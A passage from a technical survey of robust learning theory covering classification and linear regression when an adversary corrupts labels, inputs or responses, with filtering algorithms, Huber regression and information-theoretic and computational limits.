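and the left side never exceeds the right. If 60% of the mixture votes for +1, m is 0.2 and h(x) must lie between 0.33 and 0.5, which means predicting +1 with a probability between 67% and 75%. The hypothesis thus has to lean further towards the majority than the votes themselves do. Blanc produces this lean by drawing seven functions from the mixture and taking their majority vote with probability 16/19, and otherwise using a single function. Majorities of seven have a VC dimension only a constant factor above that of the original class, so a sample of order d/epsilon² is still enough.

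Votes of this kind take the learner outside the original class, and Blanc proves that this is necessary. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs and every function in the class labels exactly one of them +1. With eta = 0.1, a label-only adversary can relabel that input as -1, so the learner sees only the label -1. Predicting -1 everywhere gives an error of 10%. No function in the class predicts -1 everywhere, but a majority vote of three different ones does. A learner restricted to random mixtures of functions in the class has an error of at least 2 · eta · (1 - eta), or 18%, for some target.

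### The extra cost of replaced inputs

The same learner works under nasty noise, with a higher error. It still makes at most eta · n/2 expected mistakes on the untouched examples, but it may also misclassify all eta · n original examples that the adversary replaced, giving an expected error of at most 3 eta/2. Blanc and colleagues had already found that an error of tau under malicious noise generally becomes about tau(1 - eta) + eta under nasty noise. Setting tau to eta/(1 - eta) gives the deterministic limit of 2 eta.

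Blanc's lower bound shows that even a cleverer learner can't bring the error down to eta by getting half of the overwritten examples right. Suppose the class can label 83 inputs in every possible way, the correct labels are independent coin tosses, and eta is 0.1. In the clean data, input A has probability 10%, input B has 9%, and each of the other 81 inputs has 1%. A is equally likely to be any input other than B, and the learner doesn't know which.

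The adversary overwrites every A. It turns a tenth of them into As with the wrong label and the rest into Bs with the wrong label. The learner then receives the following data:

- B makes up 18% of the examples, with its labels evenly split.
- Each of the other 82 inputs makes up 1%, always with the same label, and one of those 82 labels is wrong.

On B the learner can only guess at random, which adds 4.5% to its error. Nothing distinguishes A from the rest of the other 82 inputs. If the learner rejects the label of any one of them, that label is almost certainly correct, so its best choice is to trust them all. It then misclassifies A, which makes up 10% of the clean data. The total error is 14.5%, and it approaches 15% as the number of inputs grows. The adversary hid its most damaging false label by making a common input look rare, which it couldn't do by changing labels alone.

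The lower bound falls short of 3 eta/2 by an amount of order 1/d, so it is weak for very simple classes such as the cuts, which have a VC dimension of 1. The two-target argument for 2 eta does not require d to be large.

### What trusted unlabelled inputs are worth

If the learner knew that A should make up 10% of the data, it would notice that A makes up only 1%. It still couldn't work out the correct label, because after removing nine tenths of the As, the adversary might have flipped the labels of the rest or left them alone. But the learner could toss a coin for A as well as for B, and its error would fall from 14.5% to 9.5%.

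Blanc proves that knowing the clean input distribution lowers the optimum to eta for every class. For each function c, the learner estimates how much of the data the adversary must have changed if c is the target. There are two signs of tampering, labels that contradict c and regions that contain more inputs than they should. For any region F, the learner takes the share of received examples that contradict c or lie in F and subtracts the clean probability of F. Its estimate is the largest value it finds over a suitable collection of regions. In the example, letting F be everything except A gives the true target

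0.01 + 0.99 - 0.90 = 0.10,

which is exactly what the adversary spent.

With enough data, the estimate for the true target is unlikely to exceed eta by more than a small amount. A second minimax argument shows that a single hypothesis differs from every c by at most the estimate for that c, plus a small amount. This hypothesis is therefore within about eta of the target. Blanc's learner finds it by unrestricted search, and it is not known whether an efficient method exists.

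The learner can use a sample of clean, unlabelled inputs instead of a full description of the distribution. A sample of order d/epsilon⁴ is enough, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/epsilon² for the labelled examples. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, but these have to come from a source that the adversary can't influence. A second scrape of the same websites wouldn't qualify if the adversary can post on them.

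### No single learner for every kind of noise

Empirical risk minimization reaches all the deterministic limits, so someone who uses it needn't know which kind of noise to expect. Blanc proves that no single learner can reach the randomized optima for both label-only and malicious noise.

Suppose 70% of the received examples are copies of an input whose label is undisputed, 20% are an input z labelled +1, and 10% are z labelled -1. Malicious noise with eta = 0.1 can produce this data if the correct label of z is +1 and the adversary submitted all the -1s. Then z has a clean probability of 0.2/0.9, or 22.2%, and the optimal error is 5.6%, so a hypothesis that reaches it can predict -1 on z at most 25% of the time. Label-only noise with eta = 0.2 can produce the same data if the correct label of z is -1 and the adversary flipped two thirds of the labels on z. Then z has a clean probability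 of 30% and the optimal error is 20%, so a hypothesis that reaches it can predict +1 on z at most 67% of the time. No hypothesis can reach the optimal error in both cases, because the first requires it to predict +1 on z at least 75% of the time.

The two optima conflict because the minority labels can have different origins under the two kinds of noise. Malicious noise may have added all of them to the clean data, so the hypothesis has to lean towards the majority. If only labels can be altered, every copy of z is genuine, and the safest prediction reproduces the observed two-to-one split. A closely related condition, called multiaccuracy in research on algorithmic fairness, requires that the gap between predictions and observed labels not correlate with any function in the class. Blanc proves that this condition is equivalent to optimal learning under label-only noise when the adversary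 is oblivious.

Someone who doesn't know which kind of noise to expect can still improve on empirical risk minimization. Blanc's malicious-noise learner has an error of at most about 3 eta/2 under both label-only and nasty noise, so its guarantee is better than the deterministic limit for all three kinds of noise.

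## The computing cost of tolerating altered inputs in classification

Empirical risk minimization reaches the lowest deterministic error under label-only, malicious and nasty noise, but for many classes it takes too much computation to run. Even for halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on, finding the one with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm does it quickly on every dataset. Fast algorithms therefore have to use a different method, and the standard one for label-only noise fails when the adversary can change inputs.

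### How one distant input ruins polynomial regression

The workaround is L1 polynomial regression, a method from 2008. The learner finds the polynomial p of at most a fixed degree that minimizes the average of |y - p(x)| over the training set. It then predicts +1 wherever p(x) is above a threshold. Finding p is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently, although the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree.

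Flipped labels do limited harm to this method. A threshold drawn at random between -1 and 1 misclassifies an example with probability at most half its loss, |y - p(x)|, so the best threshold has a training error of at most half the average loss. Flipping a label changes that example's loss by at most 2, so if some polynomial fits the clean data almost perfectly, flipping a fraction eta of the labels raises its average loss by at most 2 eta. The learner's rule then has a training error of about eta or less.

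There is no such limit on the loss a moved input can add. Suppose the polynomial x³ fits 9,999 of 10,000 examples perfectly, and the adversary places the last input at x = 100. Since x³ equals a million there, this one example adds about 100 to its average loss. The zero polynomial is useless, but its average loss is exactly 1, so the regression does not select x³.

Deleting inputs that look extreme helps in one dimension but not in many. Suppose clean inputs have 100 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the good polynomial divides their sum by 10 and cubes the result. On clean inputs, the sum divided by 10 is also standard Gaussian. If the adversary submits an input whose coordinates all equal 1, no coordinate is unusual and the input's length of 10 is typical, but the polynomial equals 1,000. The learner doesn't know which polynomial is the good one, so it has to guard against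 such inputs for every candidate polynomial at once.

### Iterative polynomial filtering

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solved this problem for nasty noise. Their learner needs a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs. It considers every polynomial up to a certain degree whose average absolute value on the reference sample is tiny and whose average square is bounded. If the training inputs were clean, none of these polynomials could have a large average on them. The filter works as follows:

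1. Remove every input at which any of these polynomials exceeds a fixed cap.
2. Find the polynomial with the largest average over the inputs that remain. If that average is small, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least R times as often on the training inputs as on the reference inputs. Remove all training inputs above the threshold and go back to step 2.

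R is 2 for nasty noise. Suppose the polynomial's absolute value exceeds 5 on 100 of 10,000 training inputs, but an estimate from the reference sample is that only 20 clean inputs would exceed it. The filter removes all 100, of which at most about 20 are clean. Over the whole run, it removes no more clean examples than corrupted ones, apart from a small allowance.

A suitable threshold always exists. The average absolute value of a polynomial equals the share of inputs on which that value exceeds a threshold, added up over all thresholds. If the training share were less than R times the reference share at every threshold, the training average would be less than R times a tiny number, and the filter would have stopped at step 2. Each round removes at least one input, so there are at most as many rounds as examples. The learner then runs ordinary L1 regression on the remaining examples.

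Many corrupted examples may survive the filter, but the error they can cause is limited. Let p be a polynomial that approximates the target closely. On clean inputs p is close to -1 or 1, so p² - 1 is close to zero and is one of the polynomials that the filter checks. After filtering, p² therefore averages at most about 1 over the surviving corrupted inputs, unless there are too few of them to matter. The average of |p| can't exceed the square root of the average of p², so it is also at most about 1. |p| can still be large at a few of these inputs, but only if it is small enough at the others to keep the average down. The absolute error of p on the surviving corrupted examples then averages at most about 2, which is about the error that a flipped label causes at a clean input.

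Suppose the adversary replaces 1,000 of 10,000 examples, so eta is 0.1, and the filter catches 600 of the replacements. The filter may also remove 600 clean examples, the 400 surviving replacements may cause 400 mistakes on clean examples, and the learner may be wrong on all 1,000 originals that the adversary overwrote. If each removed clean example counts as a mistake, the total is 2,000 mistakes, an error rate of 2 eta, which is the deterministic limit.

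### What the filter costs

The table gives the running times that Klivans and colleagues report for an excess error of 0.1, where d is the number of input coordinates. It leaves out constants in the exponents and, for monotone functions under the first two kinds of noise, logarithmic factors. The last column is for an adversary who inserts as many examples as there are clean ones.

| Class of functions | Clean inputs | Label-only noise | Nasty noise | Equal number inserted |
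|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian | d^(log k) | d^(log k) | d^(k⁶) |
| Circuits of depth t and size d | Uniform on -1 and 1 | d^((log d)^(t - 1)) | d^((log d)^(t - 1)) | d^((log d)^(order t)) |
| Signs of polynomials of degree k | Gaussian | d^(k²) | d^(k²) | d^(a number that depends on k) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform on -1 and 1 | 2^(√d) | 2^(√d) | At least 2^d |

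The label-only and nasty columns are the same, which was a surprise because most researchers had believed that polynomials of this kind protected only against bad labels. The best earlier algorithm for intersections of halfspaces under nasty noise took time d^(k⁶) at this accuracy and could guarantee an error no better than 4 eta. For circuits, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2025), in *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models*, had already used a simpler filter to get close to the running time of the classic noise-free algorithm.

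The match holds only if the excess error epsilon stays fixed. For intersections of halfspaces, the exponent grows like (log k)/epsilon⁸ under nasty noise and (log k)/epsilon⁴ under label-only noise. At epsilon = 0.1, 1/epsilon⁸ is 100 million and 1/epsilon⁴ is 10,000, so neither algorithm is practical at that accuracy.

The filter also depends on the reference sample, so the clean inputs must come from a distribution that the learner can sample. Under that distribution, polynomials must rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussians and all other log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially, qualify. So do distributions with independent coordinates of -1 and 1. Some assumption about the inputs seems unavoidable, because strong evidence suggests that no efficient algorithm can learn even halfspaces from noisy labels under every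 input distribution.

### Inserting as many examples as there are clean ones

The nasty adversary controls a minority of the examples, but Klivans and colleagues also consider an adversary who can insert any number of examples but can't change or remove the clean ones. Their learner's error is at most about the number of mistakes the best function in the class makes on the whole training set, divided by the number of clean examples. With 1,000 clean examples, 1,500 inserted ones and a best function that makes 100 mistakes on all 2,500, the error bound is about 10%. If every inserted label contradicts the target and the best function makes 1,000 mistakes, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

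This learner uses a more selective filter, to avoid removing too many clean examples, and needs a stronger kind of approximation. For every function f in the class, there must be two polynomials, one never below f and one never above it, with a small average gap on clean inputs. Because the gap is a polynomial and never negative, the filter can make it small on average over all the examples that remain. Both polynomials are then close to f on most of the inserted inputs that remain, too.

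Monotone functions have no such pair of low degree. (A function is monotone if changing a coordinate from -1 to +1 never changes its output from +1 to -1.) Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with this guarantee for them, whatever its method, needs a number of clean examples that grows exponentially with d.

For the proof, suppose the target is either always +1 or always -1. The adversary draws as many fresh random inputs as there are clean ones and gives them the opposite label. In both cases, half the labels are +1 and half are -1, so the learner can only guess, and it is wrong at least half of the time on at least one of the two targets. However, some monotone function is likely to fit every training label, so the guarantee requires an error close to zero, which the learner can't achieve on both targets. Such a function is likely to exist because monotonicity constrains the labels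 of two inputs only if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. With 100 coordinates, 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 inserted ones, the chance that any such pair exists is below two in a million.

Part of the contrast with label-only noise comes from a difference in benchmarks. Label-only guarantees usually compare the learner with the best function's error over the whole distribution of noisy data, which would be 50% here. The guarantee for inserted data compares the learner with the number of mistakes the best function makes on the dataset itself, which is zero because the dataset is too small to reveal the contradiction.

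### Reaching the randomized optimum efficiently

Blanc's learner for a known input distribution has an error of about eta under nasty noise, but it relies on unrestricted search. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues replaced the search with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if it can call a routine for empirical risk minimization.

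In each round, the algorithm has a weighted mixture of functions from the class and predicts by majority votes among them. For each function c, it compares the disagreement between this prediction and c with Blanc's estimate of the tampering that c would imply. It then uses one call to the routine to shift the mixture towards functions whose disagreement is too large compared with the estimate. Averaged over many rounds, the disagreement cannot greatly exceed the estimate for any function, including the unknown target. The prediction from a randomly chosen round therefore has an error of about eta. The proof uses (300/epsilon)⁴ rounds, or 81 trillion for epsilon = 0.1.

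The routine is computationally infeasible for halfspaces, so a second version uses polynomials instead of functions from the class. Filtering once at the start doesn't give a sharp enough bound for this version, so it filters again in every round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. Repeated filtering is safe because, across all rounds, the number of clean examples removed never exceeds the number of corrupted examples removed by more than a small allowance. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed the proof for the weighted filter. For intersections of k halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the exponent of d now grows like log k/epsilon², ignoring logarithmic factors, so the newer algorithm has lower error and needs less computation than the one from 2025.

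They also show that a weaker kind of approximation, already known to govern label-only learning, is enough for Gaussian inputs and for uniform inputs of -1 and 1. So if algorithms that use only estimated averages over the data can efficiently learn a natural class under label-only noise, that class is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise. The polynomial degree rises from l in the label-only algorithm to about l²/epsilon⁴.

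### From malicious to nasty noise when any input distribution is possible

All of these algorithms rely on a known input distribution. For distribution-independent learners, which must succeed whatever the distribution is, Blanc and colleagues prove that nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. If an efficient algorithm handles malicious noise at rate eta, another handles nasty noise at the same rate, with the increase in error already described.

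The proof splits the nasty adversary's changes into removing examples and adding others. A malicious adversary can already add examples, and removing examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution. If the adversary deletes every 6 and 7 from the toy dataset, the remaining examples are a clean sample from a distribution in which those numbers never occur. A distribution-independent learner must succeed on that distribution too, although it may be wrong about 6 and 7.

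The conversion also has to make failure unlikely. Without noise, the usual way to do this is to train on several separate batches and keep the rule that does best on a held-out batch. A nasty adversary sees all the batches and can coordinate its changes across them, so the held-out batch is no longer an independent test. Blanc and colleagues construct a case in which this procedure fails and prove that a more careful one works.

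### Neutralizing an adaptive adversary with a larger sample

The nasty adversary's remaining advantage is that it knows the whole sample. Blanc and Valiant show that a learner can cancel this advantage by collecting m examples, choosing n of them at random and running the original algorithm on those n. The adversary must choose its changes without knowing which examples the learner will use.

In the earlier toy sample, the adaptive adversary exploited the chance absence of 6s and 7s. In a very large sample, every number appears about as often as expected, so the adversary has little chance variation to exploit. It can still produce the earlier even mix of all-zero and all-one coin flips. That doesn't contradict the result, because a guarantee against oblivious adversaries must already cover each outcome separately, and the mix is no worse than the worse of the two.

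The result covers label-only noise, nasty noise and deletion, with a sample of order

m = n⁴ (ln a)²/epsilon⁴.

Here epsilon is the permitted change in the probability of any outcome, and a is the largest number of versions of one example that the adversary can choose from, including the original. Under label-only noise with binary labels, a is 2. With n = 1,000 and epsilon = 0.1, m is about 5 quadrillion, ignoring constant factors. Under nasty noise, a is the number of possible examples, so if inputs are 1,000 bits long, m is a million times larger than under label-only noise.

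The true increase in sample size may be far smaller, but some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a source produces at most N different values, all equally likely, and the learner must estimate how many there are. About √N examples are enough against oblivious deletion, because the learner can estimate the number of values from the repeats. An adaptive adversary can delete the few repeats, and the learner then needs about N examples. Blanc and Valiant also prove that random subsampling can't avoid some dependence on ln a.

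### A cryptographic gap when the distribution is fixed

The argument about removed examples fails for a learner designed for one input distribution, because deletions may produce a distribution that it can't handle. Blanc and colleagues show that for any factor r, an efficient algorithm can learn some class accurately under malicious noise at some rate eta, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on that class under nasty noise at rate eta/r. Their result is for uniformly random inputs and assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

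In their class, the labels on one part of the input space spell out a codeword, with each bit repeated over many inputs. The labels on the other part come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key depends on the codeword, so learning the class means recovering the codeword.

A malicious adversary can add a copy showing that a bit is 0, but it can't remove a genuine example showing that the bit is 1. The learner sees the contradiction and treats the bit as erased. The code is designed so that an efficient procedure can produce a short list of candidates even when many bits are erased, and the learner then tests these candidates against the pseudorandom labels. A nasty adversary can replace the genuine examples. Every codeword has few enough 1s that the adversary can turn them all into 0s, so the learner sees the same string of zeros for every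 codeword.

The construction is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class behaves this way. The malicious-noise learner succeeds here because it uses the information in contradictory pairs, which many ordinary algorithms don't do.

An algorithm ignores contradictory pairs if adding both (x, +1) and (x, -1) to its training set never changes its output. Empirical risk minimization ignores them if it breaks ties consistently, because each pair adds exactly one mistake to every function's count. L1 polynomial regression doesn't, because a pair adds more loss to a polynomial p at inputs where |p(x)| is above 1.

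For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. If such an algorithm handles malicious noise at rate eta under a fixed distribution, an efficient algorithm handles nasty noise at any rate below eta/2 under the same distribution. A malicious adversary can imitate a replacement by adding two examples, one that contradicts the original and cancels it, and one that replaces it. The factor can't be improved in general, again assuming one-way functions exist.

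### Halfspaces with a wide margin

The guarantees so far allow an error that grows with eta. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that can reach any target error epsilon at a fixed malicious noise rate. The inputs must come from at most 64 equally weighted log-concave clusters, and every clean input must lie at least a certain distance (the margin) from the boundary.

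The algorithm first gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted inputs don't vary too much in any direction. It then minimizes the weighted hinge loss, which penalizes examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the boundary cancel out. The resulting halfspace can't misclassify a typical clean input. If it did, the many clean examples at a similar distance from the boundary would all pull towards correcting it, and the weights limit the corrupted examples' opposing pull, so the pulls wouldn't cancel.

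The guarantee holds only for noise rates up to 2⁻³², or about one example in 4.3 billion. For a target error of 1%, the margin must be about 85 times the largest standard deviation allowed for a cluster in any direction. Earlier algorithms for log-concave inputs tolerated a noise rate proportional to the target error, so unless the constants in those rates are tiny, Shen's rate is higher only for extremely small target errors. Shen made little effort to optimize the constants but says the approach can't tolerate a noise rate close to one half.

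Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, attributes the low rate to limiting outliers by variance alone. Suppose the clean standard deviation in some direction is 1 and eta is 0.01. Corrupted inputs at distance 10 add only 0.01 · 10² = 1 to the average square, which a variance limit may have to allow, but their combined pull is 0.01 · 10 = 0.1. They add 0.01 · 10⁴ = 100 to the average fourth power, so a limit on fourth powers detects them. To add no more than 1 to that average, they must be within a distance of about 3.2, where their combined pull is at most about 0.032.

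Li's algorithm uses higher powers in this way and tolerates more noise, under both malicious and nasty corruption, but its running time grows exponentially with the power. The noise rate it can tolerate is also limited to well below one half. It needs a larger margin to reach a lower error, and Li proves that methods of this kind can avoid this requirement only by using ever higher powers. These barriers don't apply to algorithms that use other information about the inputs.

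The error can fall to zero at a fixed noise rate without contradicting the limits proved by Kearns and Li. Their argument needs two targets that disagree on a share of the inputs small enough for the adversary to imitate. Li shows that such a pair requires about 1/eta clusters when clean inputs have a margin and come from equally weighted clusters. At Shen's noise rate, that would be more than four billion clusters, but the theorem allows only 64.

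## Linear regression with altered inputs and altered responses

A false response in linear regression can be wrong by any amount, whereas a false label in classification counts as at most one mistake. A single altered example can therefore ruin a regression fit.

Take the five examples (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), which lie on a line of slope 1. Least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between a response and the line. Least absolute deviations, or median regression, minimizes the sum of the sizes of the residuals. Huber regression is a compromise. Its loss for a residual r, the Huber loss, is

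r²/2 if |r| ≤ gamma, and gamma · |r| - gamma²/2 otherwise.

The table gives the slope that each method fits after a change to the last example.

| Last example | Least squares | Least absolute deviations | Huber, gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), unaltered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 50), response altered | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (50, 5), input altered | 0.055 | 0.0625 | 0.055 |
| (50, 50), both altered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

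Huber regression would still give a slope of 1.5 if the last response were five million, because an example's pull on the line stops growing once its residual exceeds gamma. But an example's pull on the slope also depends on its input, and the loss does not limit the input's effect.

Tilting the line y = x slightly around the point (2, 2) shows how this defeats least absolute deviations. The fit at each input moves in proportion to the input's distance from 2. For the first four examples these distances are 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the tilt adds 4 units of error. If the last example is at (5, 50), the tilt reduces that example's error by only 3 units, so the line does not move. If it is at (50, 5), the reduction is 48 units, so the line tilts until it passes through that example.

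An input's leverage, its power to tilt the line, grows with its distance from the other inputs. High leverage does no harm if the response fits the input, as (50, 50) shows. An adversary who controls both the input and the response can do unlimited harm. If the last example is replaced with (1,000, -1,000,000), least absolute deviations fits a line with a slope of about -1,000.

*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia et al., 2019) defines an estimator's breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted examples at which its error is still guaranteed to be small, given unlimited data. Least absolute deviations and Huber regression have a breakdown point of zero if the adversary can alter inputs and responses together, because one sufficiently distant input outweighs any number of clean examples. If the adversary can alter only responses,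 both methods have some of the strongest guarantees in robust statistics.

### Outliers chosen without regard to the inputs

Suppose each response is w·x + z, and the adversary fixes the errors z without looking at the inputs. A fraction alpha = 1 - eta of the errors are of ordinary size, and the rest can be anything. Enough data can still bring the estimate as close to w as desired, even if alpha is far below one half.

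The reason is easiest to see with one weight. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, let the clean errors have standard deviation 1, and let the adversary add 50 to 90% of the responses. Divide each response by its input:

y/x = w + z/x.

Since x is as likely to be negative as positive, every ratio, including those of the outliers, is equally likely to fall above or below w, so the median of the ratios is a good estimate of w. The outliers split almost evenly, with a random imbalance of order √n, whereas the number of clean ratios close to w is proportional to alpha · n. The typical error is about 1.6/(alpha · √n), which is 0.16 for 10,000 examples and 0.016 for a million. An adversary who could see the inputs would add 50 when x is positive and subtract 50 when it is negative, so that every outlier pushed the median in the same direction.

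d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, turn this idea into a fast algorithm for d weights. It takes one median per coordinate, subtracts the resulting fit from the responses, and repeats with fresh examples. They also prove that ordinary Huber regression has a squared error of at most a constant times

d/(alpha² · n)

for Gaussian inputs, once n is above a constant times d/alpha². With 10% of the responses clean, a million examples are thus worth roughly as much as 10,000 clean ones. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 puts about 8% of the errors between -1 and 1, and the best possible expected squared error under that noise is about 100 · d/n.

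When the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, d'Orsi and colleagues do not need the inputs to be Gaussian. They require only that no small group of examples dominate the fit in any direction. Specifically, for any weights v, no group of about d/alpha² examples may account for more than 81% of the total of (v·x)². Some limit of this kind on leverage is unavoidable.

The algorithm of Suggala and colleagues alternates between fitting least squares and discarding examples with large residuals. A fixed cut-off can leave it stuck at a bad fit when most responses are outliers, so they choose the cut-off adaptively and partly at random. In their experiments, the algorithm was up to 100 times faster than Huber regression. Their proof requires alpha to be at least of order 1/(ln ln n), while the result for Huber regression allows alpha to fall to about √(d/n). Ignoring constants, these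 limits are 0.38 and 0.01 for a million examples and 100 weights.

If only k of the d true weights are nonzero, far fewer examples are enough. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the Huber loss, which replaces d with k · ln d in the error. With 10,000 weights, 10 of them nonzero, that term falls from 10,000 to about 92.

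If the clean responses contain no noise, about d/alpha examples are enough in theory, because roughly d of them are clean and a learner could search for a large group that a single set of weights fits perfectly. That search takes too long to run, and the best known efficient algorithms need about d/alpha² examples. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor of 1/alpha². It proves that an efficient algorithm which uses only estimated averages over the data needs about √d/alpha² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the hard case used for the proof, the errors fall on an evenly spaced grid. The grid includes zero, so some responses are exactly right, but it is so fine that averages can barely distinguish it from continuous noise.

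This bound exceeds the theoretical requirement of d/alpha only when alpha is below 1/√d. With 10,000 weights and 0.1% of the responses clean, the theoretical requirement is 10 million examples, the proved barrier is 100 million, and the known algorithms need 10 billion. With 10% clean, the barrier is below the theoretical requirement, so it adds no further constraint. The paper conjectures that the true barrier is d/alpha².

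### Responses altered after a look at the input

In the adaptive model of Diakonikolas and colleagues, where a bad response may depend on its own input, the inputs are clean and Gaussian and each response has the same probability eta of being bad. For small eta, they prove that the best possible error is, up to a constant,

sigma · (√(d/n) + eta/√ln(n · eta²/d + e)),

where sigma is the standard deviation of the clean noise and e is about 2.72. The second term tends to zero as n grows, even if eta stays fixed.

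Large inputs make this possible because an error of 1 in the response changes the slope implied by that example by 1 at x = 1 but only by 1/3 at x = 3. With one weight, the learner can discard every example with |x| below a threshold t and run median regression on the rest, which divides the error from bad responses by about t. For a million examples and eta = 0.1, the recommended threshold of 2.15 leaves about 32,000 examples. Robust methods usually discard large inputs, but here those inputs are the most useful part of the data. If the inputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the error falls faster.

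The improvement is very slow. Halving the second term in this example would take 10¹⁸ examples instead of a million.

With many weights, the improvement also becomes hard to compute. Gaussian inputs with 100 coordinates nearly all have a length close to 10, so the learner can't just keep the long ones. It has to select a different subset for each direction and search over all directions at once. The paper proves that efficient algorithms based on estimated averages cannot bring the error below a constant times sigma · eta. To reach an error of sigma · delta, they would need a number of examples that grows like d raised to a power proportional to (eta/delta)². A similar limit applies to low-degree polynomial tests, another standard model of efficient algorithms. Median regression is easy to compute and achieves an error of sigma · (√(d/n) + eta). Because the logarithm grows slowly, an efficient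 learner loses little accuracy at realistic sample sizes.

### A ladder from contaminated noise to altered inputs

Small changes in the adversary's powers decide whether the error can vanish. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare several models, of which five lead from the mildest alteration of a response to altered inputs:

1. **Contaminated noise.** The adversary replaces the error term, independently of the input.
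2. **Replaced response.** The adversary replaces the whole response, independently of the input.
3. **Adaptive response.** The bad response may depend on the input, but the corruption rate is eta at every input.
4. **Varying rate.** The inputs are still clean, but the corruption rate may differ between inputs as long as it averages eta.
5. **Altered inputs of bounded density.** The adversary replaces inputs as well, but its inputs can be at most 1/eta times as common in any region as clean ones would be.

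The first two models are special cases of the third, and the third is a special case of both the fourth and the fifth. The error can vanish in the first three models when eta is a small constant, but in the last two it cannot fall below a constant times sigma · eta, whatever the sample size.

The method of ratios breaks when the adversary replaces responses instead of contaminating the noise. Suppose the true slope is 3 and the adversary sets 20% of the responses to zero. The ratios y/x for those examples are all zero, which is below 3 whatever the sign of x, so they no longer cancel out. With clean noise of standard deviation 1, the median of all the ratios converges to about 2.59 as the learner collects more examples. The adaptive model still allows other estimators to reach 3.

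The permanent error first appears in the fourth model, even though the adversary has not yet altered any inputs. Suppose sigma is 1 and the true slope is either 0 or 0.35. At an input x, the clean responses follow a bell curve centred on either 0 or 0.35x. The two curves nearly coincide when x is small and move apart as it grows. The adversary can add responses where the other curve is higher, until the learner sees the same distribution for both slopes. This requires a corruption rate of about 1% at x = 0.1, 12% at x = 1 and 29% at x = 3, and the average over all inputs is just under 10%. The learner then cannot tell the slopes apart, however much data it has, so any estimate is at least 0.175 away from one of them. If the rate had to be 10% at every input, the adversary could not make the distributions match at large inputs, and the learner could use those inputs to identify the slope.

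Altered inputs of bounded density give the adversary the same opportunity. With eta = 0.1, the adversary can draw all its inputs from the region where |x| is above 1.64, which contains a tenth of the clean distribution. Altered examples then slightly outnumber clean ones there, so the learner can no longer trust the large inputs. None of the altered inputs is unusual, so no test for distant inputs would remove them. A lower bound published in 2020 seemed to show that the error couldn't vanish in the adaptive model either. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that its construction changed the distribution of the inputs, so the bound applies to the bounded-density model instead.

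An adversary who sees the whole sample and picks which responses to alter also causes an error of order sigma · eta. With Gaussian inputs, Huber regression achieves this error up to a logarithmic factor in the number of weights. If the adversary can replace inputs too, the best possible error stays at the same order, but the learner needs a different algorithm because Huber regression fails when the adversary adds distant inputs.

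### Filtering inputs before Huber regression

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, repair Huber regression by cleaning the inputs first. Their guarantee covers nasty noise. In the basic version, the clean inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and their fourth powers have a bounded average. The method has three steps:

1. Pair up the examples and subtract one from the other in each pair, which makes the clean noise symmetric. Divide by √2 to restore the original variance.
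2. Find the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the variance is too large, delete examples at random, favouring those far out in that direction, and repeat.
3. Run Huber regression on the examples that remain.

The filter uses only the inputs, not the responses. It resembles the polynomial filter for classification but checks only variances. In the five-point example, a filter with a suitable limit on the variance would remove the example with input 50, and the other four would give a slope of 1.

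The filter may miss many altered examples, but the two steps together limit the harm. At the true weights, the Huber loss limits each example's pull in a direction v to gamma · |v·x|. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the combined pull of the surviving altered examples, averaged over the dataset, is at most

gamma · √eta · √V,

where V is their contribution to the average of (v·x)². The clean examples pull back in proportion to the distance from the true weights, so the final error is of the same order as this bound.

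If the filter only keeps V below a constant, the error is of order gamma · √eta. It can do better for Gaussian inputs when the clean variance is known. The clean examples alone then account for almost all of the permitted variance, even if the adversary has deleted the most extreme ones. That leaves V of order eta · ln(1/eta), and the error falls to about

gamma · (√(d/n) + eta · √ln(1/eta)).

At eta = 0.01, √eta is 0.1 and eta · √ln(1/eta) is 0.021. Gamma can be a constant multiple of sigma, so this is close to the unavoidable error of order sigma · eta.

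When the covariance of the inputs (their variances and correlations) is unknown, the learner can't tell whether extra variance in some direction is natural or was added by the adversary. In this case, Pensia and colleagues guarantee only an error of order √eta. A known lower bound for algorithms based on estimated averages suggests that this is about the best an efficient method can do with far fewer than d² examples.

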